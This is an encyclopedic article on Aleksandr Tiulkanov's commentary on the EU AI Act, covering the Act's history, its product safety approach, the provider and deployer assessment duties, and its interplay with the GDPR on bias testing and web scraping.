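# Aleksandr Tiulkanov's commentary on the EU AI Act

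## Who Tiulkanov is and how the AI Act became law

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties for companies and public bodies that build AI systems, sell them or use them at work. Aleksandr Tiulkanov (also written Alexander Tyulkanov) is a technology lawyer in Strasbourg who explains the Act to the people who have to apply it, mostly governance and compliance staff. He does this through LinkedIn posts, a newsletter, courses, webinars and interviews.

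Tiulkanov told Debbie Reynolds on *The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast* that he started out in Russia as a generalist commercial lawyer, negotiating transactions and sometimes litigating. In 2015 he began a second law degree at the University of Edinburgh, in innovation, technology and the law, when he knew of no legislation aimed specifically at AI. As the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, approached, he joined Deloitte Legal and advised companies on collecting and transferring data. Some of these clients were combining data sets to train models, and that work drew him from data protection into AI governance. He went on to draft and analyse legislative proposals, and in 2021 he moved from Moscow to Strasbourg to work for the Council of Europe. RegHorizon's undated profile, *Aleksandr Tiulkanov*, gives his title there as Special Adviser on Digital Development. He later set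 up his own consultancy.

Publicity for his interviews presents his Council of Europe job as more important than he does. The page for a June 2023 podcast, Voicebot's *Aleksandr Tiulkanov on AI Policy, Laws, Regulation*, calls his work there "influential", describes the organisation as "a key player in the latest EU AI regulatory framework", and counts it among the governments he has worked for. The Council of Europe is an international organisation of 46 states, best known for the European Court of Human Rights. It is not a government or part of the EU, though people easily confuse it with the Council of the European Union, where ministers from EU member governments vote on laws such as the AI Act. The Council of Europe has its own AI treaty, and Nardocci (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence at the Crossroads*, treats its efforts on AI and the EU's as belonging to different legal orders.

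Tiulkanov told Reynolds that when he worked at the Council of Europe, it had finished a feasibility study and was preparing to negotiate its AI convention. He gave the secretariat policy advice and analysis but took no part in the negotiations, and he thinks the convention reflects his advice only "to some extent". His timeline is consistent with a 2021 Council of Europe meeting record, according to which a new committee would take over the drafting from 2022. The notes to Reynolds's episode also mention work with the United Nations, which he does not bring up in the conversation. He was therefore an outside reader of the AI Act while it was being made, and his commentary on it should be judged by how well he reads the text. He later became involved in applying the Act as an independent expert on the European committee that writes the technical standards.

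He also has a commercial stake in the law. On Bluesky, Tiulkanov (2025) advertised the fifth cohort of his AI Act course, which counts for 13 continuing education credits for people certified by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. He offers recorded webinars to paying subscribers on Patreon. In April 2025 he attacked the law firm DLA Piper's guide to the Act as "full of errors". Whether or not the criticism is fair, he and the firm compete for some of the same readers. A consultant gains when clients believe that the Act matters and that they cannot manage it alone, which gives him a reason to stress how widely people misread it. But this incentive does not explain everything he writes. In his earliest traceable article on the Act, he tells chatbot makers that they have less to fear than the press had led them to think.

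### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and sets duties for each group. It bans a few practices outright. REVERA's *AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists social scoring, behavioural manipulation and real-time biometric identification, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. The firm's phrase "fully prohibited" overstates the third ban, which concerns police use of live remote identification in places open to the public, such as face recognition on street cameras, and has narrow exceptions, including searches for missing persons. The list of bans may also grow. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that negotiators in 2026 had discussed adding AI "nudification" apps, in a round of talks that ended without a deal.

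Most of the Act's text concerns high-risk systems. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) sets out, as a series of questions, the two ways a system can become high-risk. The first relies on existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product such as a lift or a toy, and the EU rules for that product require an assessment by an outside body. The second is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Only certain uses in each area are covered, so the employment heading includes software that filters job applications but not software that books interview rooms.

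The next level down carries transparency duties. CMS gives the example of a chatbot, which must let people know that they are dealing with a machine. The Act largely leaves everything else unregulated, from spam filters to AI in video games.

General-purpose AI models fit this scheme poorly because they can be put to almost any use, so their risk does not follow from their purpose. A model here means the trained component, and a system is the product built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models. The Act therefore covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which sets baseline duties for providers, with lighter duties for open-source models and stricter ones for the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk".

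The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. For example, a company that sells software for screening CVs is a provider, and an employer who uses it to screen applications is a deployer. Providers have most of the duties for high-risk systems. Peters (2023) noted in *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version* that duties would also apply to providers and deployers outside the EU if their systems were used or had effects inside it, and the final Act has a similar territorial scope.

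### From proposal to law

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. PISM's *EU Proposes Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) presented it as the first attempt anywhere at comprehensive rules for AI. The proposal regulated applications, which it already sorted into risk groups, and it called deployers "users". According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a campaign group's study of lobbying, much of the later debate was about which applications would count as high-risk, what obligations their makers would have, and whether the companies or independent reviewers would check compliance.

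The member states settled their position, the Council's "general approach", on 6 December 2022. They agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations, as Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act* recounts. They also narrowed the high-risk group by exempting systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a human decision. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days earlier, so the idea of regulating general-purpose AI predates the excitement about chatbots, although that excitement soon dominated discussion of it.

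Tiulkanov gained a wider audience with a flowchart he drew in January 2023 for deciding when ChatGPT is safe to use. UNESCO reprinted it in a guide for universities, and Royal Roads University took it from that guide for its students. Purgathofer objected within weeks that the flowchart was dangerously simple, because it sorts every output into true or false and leaves out what happens to the data people type in.

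Tiulkanov's first piece on the Act that survives in full is a newsletter article from the following month, *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*. It is undated, but it discusses parliamentary amendments from early February. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, an essay dated 16 February, place those amendments in the previous week. Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation had written that the EU was about to put generative AI tools such as ChatGPT in the high-risk group. Tiulkanov admits that he had joined in the worry, with the caveat that he wanted to see the legal wording. He then searched the Parliament's website and found what were probably the amendments in question, numbers 3237 and 3238, from groups led by Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the two members in charge of the file.

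Both would have added to Annex III any system meant to produce, from limited human input, complex text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". One version exempted text that a human reviews and for which someone in the EU bears legal or editorial responsibility, and the other exempted evidently artistic or fictional work. Tiulkanov reasons that ChatGPT's text cannot falsely appear human because ChatGPT shows it only to the person who typed the prompt, who knows a machine wrote it. He calls it "another matter" if the user then passes the text off as their own. He adds that the Council's "purely accessory" exemption would cover such tools anyway.

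Tiulkanov was right on the main point because he had read the text: neither amendment covered generative AI as a whole. But his conclusion that ChatGPT was "obviously" out of scope is too strong, because it holds only if "a person" means the user. The amendments gave news articles, opinion pieces and scientific papers as examples, and the people deceived by a fake news article are its readers. If "a person" includes readers, a tool sold for writing such articles might well have fallen under the rule, subject to the exceptions. He also uses the Council's text without mentioning the obligations it placed on general-purpose systems. In the comments, an academic at the Hertie School objected that calling high-risk duties "stringent" would scare off developers when the costs were tolerable.

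The more durable part of the article concerns legal technique. The Commission was to have the power to add uses to Annex III later, but only within its eight areas. The amendments would have created a ninth, headed "Other applications". Tiulkanov acknowledged that this catch-all would let the EU respond quickly to a dangerous new use. But he objected that it would leave developers unsure of their legal position and let the Commission bypass Parliament and Council on a highly important question. The final Act has eight areas and no catch-all, as he had hoped, though nothing suggests that his article influenced this. The "purely accessory" clause survived in altered form. An Annex III system can now avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision, but never if it profiles people. The exemption therefore depends on what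 a system is for, and having a person use it through a chat window is not enough to qualify.

Helberger and Diakopoulos instead argued from the same reports that a law based on the risk of particular uses was too limited to deal with ChatGPT, because people use it in so many contexts. Parliament moved partway toward their view in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. EVN Report gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The text put duties directly on providers of "foundation models", defined as models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* describes this as perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Parliament also rewrote the definition of an AI system, which the Commission had based on a list of programming techniques.

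Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, one of the most contested and most heavily lobbied questions was whether to regulate the makers of foundation models at all. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in November 2023 that the large technology companies had largely succeeded in keeping such requirements out. But the deal of 8 December 2023 did impose duties on general-purpose models and introduced the category of systemic risk. Resistance from the German, French and Italian governments still left the outcome in doubt until the member states' ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament passed it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May.

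Critics say the rules on general-purpose AI fit poorly with the rest of the Act. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* argues that lawmakers in a hurry "bolted" them onto a nearly finished law. The Council had already addressed general-purpose AI systems in its 2022 position, but the separate regime for models did come late. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* argues that the difficulty lies in the law's design, because product safety rules work when a product has one purpose whose risks someone can assess, and a general-purpose model has no such purpose. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, are more favourable. They see a shift from reacting to technology towards anticipating it, but doubt how enforceable and future-proof the result is.

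### How much of his commentary survives

Tiulkanov told Reynolds that he had followed the Act "from the very beginning", but little in the public record shows what he thought at the time. No comments he made on the 2021 proposal, or on the trilogues while they were under way, can be traced. The sources from the years of negotiation are the newsletter article, which also quotes a passage from the previous week's issue, and the Voicebot interview of 8 June 2023, six days before Parliament's vote. Much of the interview concerns training data, copyright and defamation. Voicebot's page also mentions a "colorfully-titled" post, "Let's not bomb the AI data centers just yet", but no copy can be found under that title. His remarks to Reynolds about the proposal and the trilogues are brief and were made in hindsight, after the first official guidelines had appeared. He said that the institutions debated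 and "finally reached some consensus".

The record of Tiulkanov's commentary is fuller from 2025, when the Act was already in force. By then he was posting on how to distinguish the Act's various assessments and giving webinars on its overlap with the GDPR and on general-purpose models. Most of his recorded commentary is therefore advice on applying a finished text, and much of that advice starts from a claim about what kind of law the Act is.

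## Reading the Act as a product safety law

Tiulkanov holds that the AI Act is a product safety law, like the EU's rules on toys and lifts. On *The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast* he added that "not everybody" grasped this at the start. BABL AI's *An Interview with Aleksandr Tiulkanov* (2024) also covers the Act's place in product safety legislation, along with the confusion around conformity assessments.

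The confusion is understandable, because many of the people who now apply the Act came to it from data protection, as Tiulkanov did. The GDPR governs what an organisation does with personal data and gives individuals rights against that organisation, such as access and erasure. Product safety law sets the requirements a product must meet before it goes on sale and makes the manufacturer prove that it meets them. A privacy lawyer looking for individual rights in the AI Act will find only a couple, late in the text.

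### From requirement to presumption

Since 1985, the EU has written product laws that contain only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, according to the European Commission's reply to a 2025 inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Tiulkanov describes the same division of labour, in which the legislator formulates "the results to be achieved" and standards bodies develop solutions that companies may adopt. For the AI Act, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations. Tiulkanov sits on their joint committee, JTC 21. In its standardisation request, the Commission identifies the essential requirements as Articles 9 to 15, which range from risk management and data quality to human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

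Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring system and a bank uses it to decide on personal loans. Scoring people's creditworthiness is one of the uses in Annex III, so the system is high-risk. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. A standard can fill that gap with a method that specifies which error rates to measure, on which applicants, and what to write down. The company may use its own method instead, but it then has to show that the method achieves what the Act requires.

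A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to show that the product does not conform. Under Article 40, reproduced as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration*, the presumption arises only once the standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal, and it extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Tiulkanov stresses that it is "only presumption". He is more careful here than the Commission, which told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on such standards are "automatically deemed compliant". If an authority finds that the scoring system keeps turning down reliable borrowers from one ethnic group, the company cannot settle the case just by showing that it followed the standard.

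EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be listed in the Official Journal, on 14 October 2026 according to IBF Solutions. It covers how a provider organises its work, so the scoring company can rely on it for its internal procedures. For now, the company has to work out for itself how to show that its scores are accurate enough.

Tiulkanov is right that the standards are voluntary, but ignoring them is expensive for some companies. A provider of biometric systems may check its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. The credit-scoring company can assess itself whether or not it applies the standards.

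### How much of the Act fits

The high-risk rules support Tiulkanov's reading of the Act as a product safety law. They use terms from product law, such as CE marking and market surveillance authorities, and lawmakers have since tied them more closely to other product rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the Commission limit particular requirements where existing law on a product already gives equivalent protection. It also postpones the high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, partly because the standards were late. This delay suggests that companies could not easily comply without standards.

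Other parts of the Act are quite unlike product safety law. Its bans apply to deployers as well as sellers. The 2026 amendments added a ban on AI that generates realistic intimate images of people without their consent, which also covers deployers who use a lawful, general-purpose tool to make such images. Toy safety law has no comparable rule against misusing a safe toy. Tiulkanov's description therefore suits the high-risk rules better than the Act as a whole, but his audience of compliance staff has most of its work to do under those rules.

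Tiulkanov told Reynolds that the standards are mainly for providers but also help deployers, who use the product, because providers must build in the features and write the documents that deployers need to meet their own duties. In the example, the bank must follow the company's instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight. That person needs to know what a score of 580 means and for which applicants the scores are less reliable, and Article 13 requires the company to supply such information. A sensible bank would ask for it before signing the contract, because poor documentation would make the bank's duties harder to meet without removing them.

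Tiulkanov defined trustworthiness similarly on Bluesky on 22 April 2025, writing that a trustworthy system meets stakeholder expectations "in a verifiable way". He took the definition from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI concepts and terms. Requiring verification is useful because the company's assurance that its scores are fair means little until someone can test it. "Stakeholder expectations" is harder to apply. The bank wants few defaults and the applicant wants fair treatment, and the definition offers no way to choose when these conflict. Tiulkanov does count affected people among the stakeholders, and he told Reynolds that some stakeholder requirements are also legal ones, in which case the law sets a minimum. But an applicant has a right not to suffer discrimination whether or not anyone expects the bank to respect it.

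### Three procedures

On 29 April 2025 Tiulkanov announced a LinkedIn article on how to distinguish risk management, conformity assessment and the fundamental rights impact assessment. All three involve examining a high-risk system and documenting the results, so they are easy to confuse. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), published the same month, is a step-by-step guide to conformity assessment alone.

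The distinction is Tiulkanov's teaching point. The content of each procedure comes from the Act, whose text is on the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 43* and *Article 27* pages. In the credit-scoring example, the work falls out like this:

| Procedure | Who does it | When | What it must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The scoring company | From development until the system goes out of use | The remaining risks to health, safety and fundamental rights are acceptable |
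| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The scoring company | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | The system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | The bank | Before first use, with updates when circumstances change | Whom the bank's use of the system could harm, and what the bank will do about it |

Under Article 9, the company works out what could go wrong when a bank uses the scores as intended or misuses them in a foreseeable way. Suppose its tests show that the scores are less accurate for people with short credit histories, many of them young or new to the country. The company must try to remove the problem through design as far as is technically feasible, perhaps with better training data. It then adds controls for any remaining risk, such as a warning on scores based on little data, and tells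 the bank about the scores' limits. It must set its test metrics and thresholds in advance so that it can't later choose ones the system happens to pass. The company continues this work after the sale, using data on how the system performs in practice.

Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the bank closes its branches and sends every refusal by email, with nobody to call, Article 9 doesn't cover the resulting risks because the company can't control those decisions.

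Conformity assessment is a check before sale, and for credit scoring the company does it alone, under a procedure that the Act calls internal control. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) lists the steps. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to see whether the scoring system meets the essential requirements, and verifies that development and later monitoring match that documentation. Risk management is one of the essential requirements, so its records are evidence in the assessment. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the initial assessment do not require a new assessment. Article 43 does not currently involve notified bodies in credit scoring, but the Commission may later require them there too.

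The bank is responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for most uses in Annex III. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, and Recital 96 gives banks as an example. The bank describes the lending process in which it will use the scores, and how long and how often it will use them. It identifies the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they risk, taking the company's information into account. It then sets out how it will arrange human oversight, following the company's instructions, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Finally, it notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The Act's text directly supports Tiulkanov's point about documentation, since the bank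 needs the company's documents to identify harms and arrange human oversight properly.

The bank probably makes the most serious mistake when it takes the CE marking to mean that someone has already dealt with fundamental rights. The provider assessed a product, without knowing that this bank automatically refuses everyone who scores below 600 or that refused applicants cannot reach a human being. Those choices largely determine who gets hurt, and nobody will have examined them. In similar cases, the Act lets the bank rely on an impact assessment that the provider has already carried out, but a declaration of conformity is not an impact assessment, and the bank would still have to notify the authority.

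If the company treats risk management as a form to fill in once for the conformity assessment, it may miss a recession that changes who defaults and makes the scores unreliable. If it manages risk very well but skips the assessment, it breaks the law even if the system never harms anyone.

A bank that only uses the system does not have to do a conformity assessment. If it substantially modifies the system or sells it under its own name, it becomes the provider and must follow the provider's procedures. In that case, the 2026 amendments require the original company to give the bank sufficient technical documentation and disclose known failure modes.

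Mantelero (2025), by contrast, favours a more coherent framework that combines the Act's different assessments, with clearer criteria and a role for the people whose rights are at stake. This is partly compatible with Tiulkanov's distinction. The company and the bank control different facts, so each needs its own duty, but the bank should not have to rediscover a weakness that the company has already found in testing. Lawmakers have allowed some duties to be combined, mainly with procedures under other laws. The company may combine its risk management with the risk procedures that other EU laws require. Since the 2026 amendments, the bank may refer to, or copy in, relevant parts of the impact assessment it has made under data protection law.

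### Fundamental rights and the limits of standards

Scholars doubted the product safety approach from the beginning. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the proposal to product safety law from the 1980s. They wrote that standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights, would arguably do the real rule-making. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter on the law as adopted, examines its regulatory architecture and still finds "good reasons for skepticism". *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) questions how well a risk-based approach protects fundamental rights. It also criticises the Act as risk regulation, because the Act lacks a risk-benefit analysis and relies little on empirical evidence.

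The word "acceptable" in Article 9 is harder to apply to fairness than to physical safety. Everyone agrees that a lift should not fall, but people can disagree about whether a credit score is fair. If a scoring system wrongly rejects 8 in 100 reliable borrowers with long credit histories and 14 in 100 with short ones, engineers can measure both rates, and a standard can prescribe how. Whether the gap is acceptable is a question about fairness, and the Act gives no figure. The company selling the system can't simply remove every disparity, because when two groups repay at different rates, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both will generally produce different error rates. Under internal control, the company has to decide which kind of equality to give up, unless a standard already specifies this.

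It therefore matters who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It argued that the process should be open because the Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It wanted the experts' affiliations made public and consultants on the committees to name the clients they represent. Tiulkanov, who openly advertises his work on the standards, is a consultant with private and public clients, so the second demand could apply to him.

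In its reply, the European Commission pointed to its supervision. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed the draft standards in February 2025. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard even after its reference appears in the Official Journal. But the Commission said that it is not allowed to interfere with technical content once a standard fits the legal requirements. It had earlier told the complainant that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission plans to check that each standard guarantees a level of protection, but it has little basis for that check where the Act specifies no level, as with the gap in error rates.

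According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. This is evidence that consumers had some access to the process, but little evidence of how much they influenced it.

Critics who complain that lawmakers used product safety methods agree with Tiulkanov about what the lawmakers did, so their complaint does not refute his reading. It would count against him only if he claimed that following a standard settles the question of rights, and his remark that it is "only presumption" suggests he does not. A standard can also be valuable without deciding what is fair, if it makes the company measure and record how its system treats different groups, which gives a court or an authority evidence to judge. The presumption covers the AI Act's requirements and gives the company no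 defence under equality law or the GDPR.

The fundamental rights impact assessment is another answer. It comes from outside the product safety tradition because it concerns a particular user and the people that user affects. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, welcomed the assessment but urged the Commission to make it effective. That worry is reasonable because the company must judge its remaining risks acceptable, while Article 27 only requires the bank to describe the harms and plan for them. Many deployers have no such duty. A private employer, for example, can screen job applications with AI without an Article 27 assessment, which leaves applicants more dependent on the provider's self-assessment and on older law, including the GDPR.

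## Using personal data under both the AI Act and the GDPR

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants may want to know whether the software disadvantages applicants from one ethnic group. The software can do this even if ethnic origin is removed from its inputs, because it can pick up on related information such as postcodes, schools or languages. The company therefore has to compare results between groups, which requires knowing each applicant's ethnic origin. But ethnic origin, like health and religion, is one of the GDPR's special categories of data, which the GDPR forbids processing unless an exception applies.

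The AI Act makes the problem more pressing because the data rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* require providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act can seem to require something the GDPR forbids. Tiulkanov said on *The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast* that he hears "a lot" about tension between the two laws and tries to correct what he sees as a misunderstanding.

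### A baseline and an exception

Tiulkanov calls the GDPR, which also covers training models on personal data, the "baseline", and the AI Act adds to it. Article 10(5) of the original Act applied to providers of high-risk systems who wanted to use sensitive data to counter bias. In his paraphrase, it required them to do "this, this and this in addition". He sees no tension between the two laws, at least "on this particular matter", because a company can comply with both at once.

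Article 10(5) allowed a provider to use sensitive data only where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and only under six conditions. The European Union's 2026 amendments deleted the paragraph and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a:

- Other data, including anonymised or synthetic (artificially generated) data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider sets technical limits on reuse and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
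- The provider controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality see the data.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

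Tiulkanov also described a second function of Article 10(5). The provision adds conditions for providers of high-risk systems, which alone would leave them worse off than everyone else, but it can also help them use one of the GDPR's exceptions. That exception, Article 9(2)(g), covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A good purpose is not enough to invoke it; a company needs an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. Tiulkanov reads Article 10(5) as such a law, and its six conditions can serve as the safeguards. His picture of a baseline with additions therefore understates what the provision does, because it gives providers an exception that most of them could not otherwise use.

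Under these conditions, if the recruitment company deletes its data on ethnic origin after correcting a bias, the company has to collect the data again if the software's behaviour changes a year later. An employer that uses this permission to ask its own applicants about their origin cannot pass the answers to the software company. The provision also does not oblige applicants to answer.

### The gap outside the high-risk group

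Recruitment software is high-risk under Annex III, so its provider could use Article 10(5). A music streaming service that wanted to check whether its recommender gives musicians of one ethnic origin less exposure could not use it, because the recommender is not high-risk.

Tiulkanov concedes this gap and calls the concern legitimate. By his account of the law before the 2026 amendments, such a developer needed people's explicit consent, data that they had "manifestly made public" themselves, or some other EU or national law that allowed the processing. He called some of these grounds "very exotic". Consent is the most obvious ground, but relying on it can skew the test results if the musicians who feel badly treated are more willing to take part than the rest.

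He sums this up as "real challenges" but "no tension". The distinction holds up, although the streaming service might not see much difference, since it wants to find out whether it treats people unfairly and data protection law hinders it. That obstacle comes from the GDPR alone, because the AI Act does not require the service to look for bias. The two laws can conflict only where the Act does require a search for bias, and for those systems the Act also contains the exception.

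### Objections to the "no tension" view

In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) dispute that last step. They find an "uneasy tension" because, in their view, Article 10(5) does not create an independent legal basis under the GDPR. They consider the mention of substantial public interest in Recital 70 of the Act insufficient, since EU or national law must still define the conditions for relying on that ground. They conclude that deployers may be expected to correct bias with sensitive data while struggling to find a lawful way to do it.

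If Graux and colleagues are right, Tiulkanov's argument fails for the recruitment company, which would have to look for bias and meet six conditions but would have no exception to rely on. Their objection is weak, however, because Article 10(5) was itself EU law and set out detailed conditions. They also cite Article 2(7) for the rule that the Act leaves the GDPR intact. The original wording of Article 2(7), shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applied that rule "without prejudice to" Article 10(5). Lawmakers would hardly have needed those words if Article 10(5) changed nothing about what the GDPR allows. In addition, Article 10(5) was addressed to providers, not to the deployers Graux and colleagues are concerned about.

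Data protection authorities read the provision as Tiulkanov does. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the planned amendments in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They treat Article 10(5) as a specific case of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). They add that all the GDPR's conditions still apply, which matches what Tiulkanov calls the "baseline". Lawmakers took the same view in July 2026, when they wrote in a recital that the Act "provides a legal basis" for such processing. A recital is not binding by itself, and the final interpretation would be up to the Court of Justice.

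The study is still a useful reminder that a company relying on an exception from the ban on processing sensitive data also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as it would for any personal data. A provider with a duty to look for bias can probably rely on that legal obligation. A company that tests voluntarily will more likely have to rely on its legitimate interests and weigh them against the interests of the people whose data it uses.

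The case for friction is stronger outside bias testing, so Tiulkanov's qualifier "on this particular matter" is important. Graux and colleagues point out that people have a right to have their data erased, but developers have no workable way to do this once a model has absorbed the data into its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They also describe an employer whose recruitment system changes when the provider updates it. Neither law makes clear whether the employer must then redo its data protection and fundamental rights assessments. In *EU AI Act*, an October 2026 overview for the privacy association IAPP, Fazlioglu still found "tension and inconsistency" between the laws in some cases. The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that they could adopt the final version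 by the end of the year.

### How the Omnibus widened the permission

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission in Article 10(5) to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. Article 10(5) required processing to be strictly necessary, but the proposal would have required it only to be "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others. The EDPB and EDPS supported the wider scope in principle, but asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity for all systems, to limit the permission to sufficiently serious cases when a system is not high-risk, and to give examples.

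Lawmakers adopted much of this advice. The final Article 4a covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other systems and models. Everyone must meet the strict necessity test and all six conditions. For the newly included groups, the bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The recital gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The article also states that it does not require these groups to test for bias.

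The streaming service may now have a way to run its test. Less exposure means less income for the musicians, so the service could argue that the bias amounts to discrimination, though it would have to show that EU law prohibits that kind of discrimination. The argument would be much harder to make if its recommender only suggested duller playlists to some listeners.

The change supports Tiulkanov's diagnosis. Lawmakers extended the existing exception to fill the gap he had pointed to, which suggests that they too saw a missing permission and not a contradiction between the laws. Part of his advice is now out of date, because a developer outside the high-risk group no longer has to look first for consent or another law, provided that the bias is serious enough and other data would not work. The recruitment company can also test its software while it prepares for the postponed high-risk duties,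 because the permission applies before they do.

### Human oversight and the choice of tool

Tiulkanov reads the rules on human oversight in the same layered way. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. He explained that a company can avoid those restrictions by having a "human in the loop", a person who reviews each decision meaningfully, considers the context and perhaps hears the individual concerned, rather than rubber-stamping the result.

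The AI Act requires that someone be able to monitor a high-risk system, intervene, or decide not to use it in a particular case, but it does not require them to review every decision. Tiulkanov calls this "human on the loop" and "human in command", terms he takes from the Commission's expert group on AI. An employer that buys recruitment software may satisfy the Act's oversight rules and still breach the GDPR if the software rejects applicants automatically and a manager watches only the overall figures and steps in when something looks wrong.

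He is sceptical about how much a rejected applicant can learn. He said that techniques for explaining a model's output after the fact sometimes produce only "justifications", which do not help a person contest the substance of a decision in court. As Graux and colleagues note, Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. That right will not help the applicant much if the employer can give only such a justification.

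Tiulkanov also advises buyers to think about data before the system is built. Usually one organisation controls the data during training and another during use, and the second can ask the first to design the system to ignore information irrelevant to the task. Before that, he would ask whether the process should be automated at all. His example is the polygraph, which he calls "in essence unscientific". This question should come before any bias test, because software that ranked applicants by their handwriting could be useless even if it treated every ethnic group equally.

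### Scraping the web for training data

Developers of generative AI collect personal data on a large scale by scraping websites for text and images. In the June 2023 interview *Aleksandr Tiulkanov on AI Policy, Laws, Regulation, and What We Really Need*, Tiulkanov said he saw no "big difference" between this and Google's crawling of the web for its search engine, which he considered generally compliant with data protection law. But he did not think developers were free to use public data for any purpose, because people had not necessarily published them with AI training in mind, and because combining many sources about the same people creates a new danger if someone gains access without permission. He therefore wanted developers to anonymise or pseudonymise the data before combining them, and to take other technical and organisational precautions.

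Three years later, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) took a broadly similar position. The July text is a consultation version, open for comments until 30 October according to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. Private companies may be able to rely on legitimate interests if they really need the personal data and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh their interest. Anonymisation and pseudonymisation are among the safeguards that count in their favour. The EDPB also expects them to take precautions before collecting data, such as excluding websites that clearly oppose scraping.

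The EDPB considers that *GC and Others*, a Court of Justice ruling on links in Google's search results, may be relevant to sensitive data that a scraper picks up incidentally. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB would extend this reasoning to AI training only case by case, and only if the developer takes measures to keep such data out of both the collection and the model's output. This gives Tiulkanov's comparison some legal support. The comparison is weakest when someone wants their data removed, because a model may repeat a personal detail that its developer cannot easily take out, whereas a search engine can drop a link.

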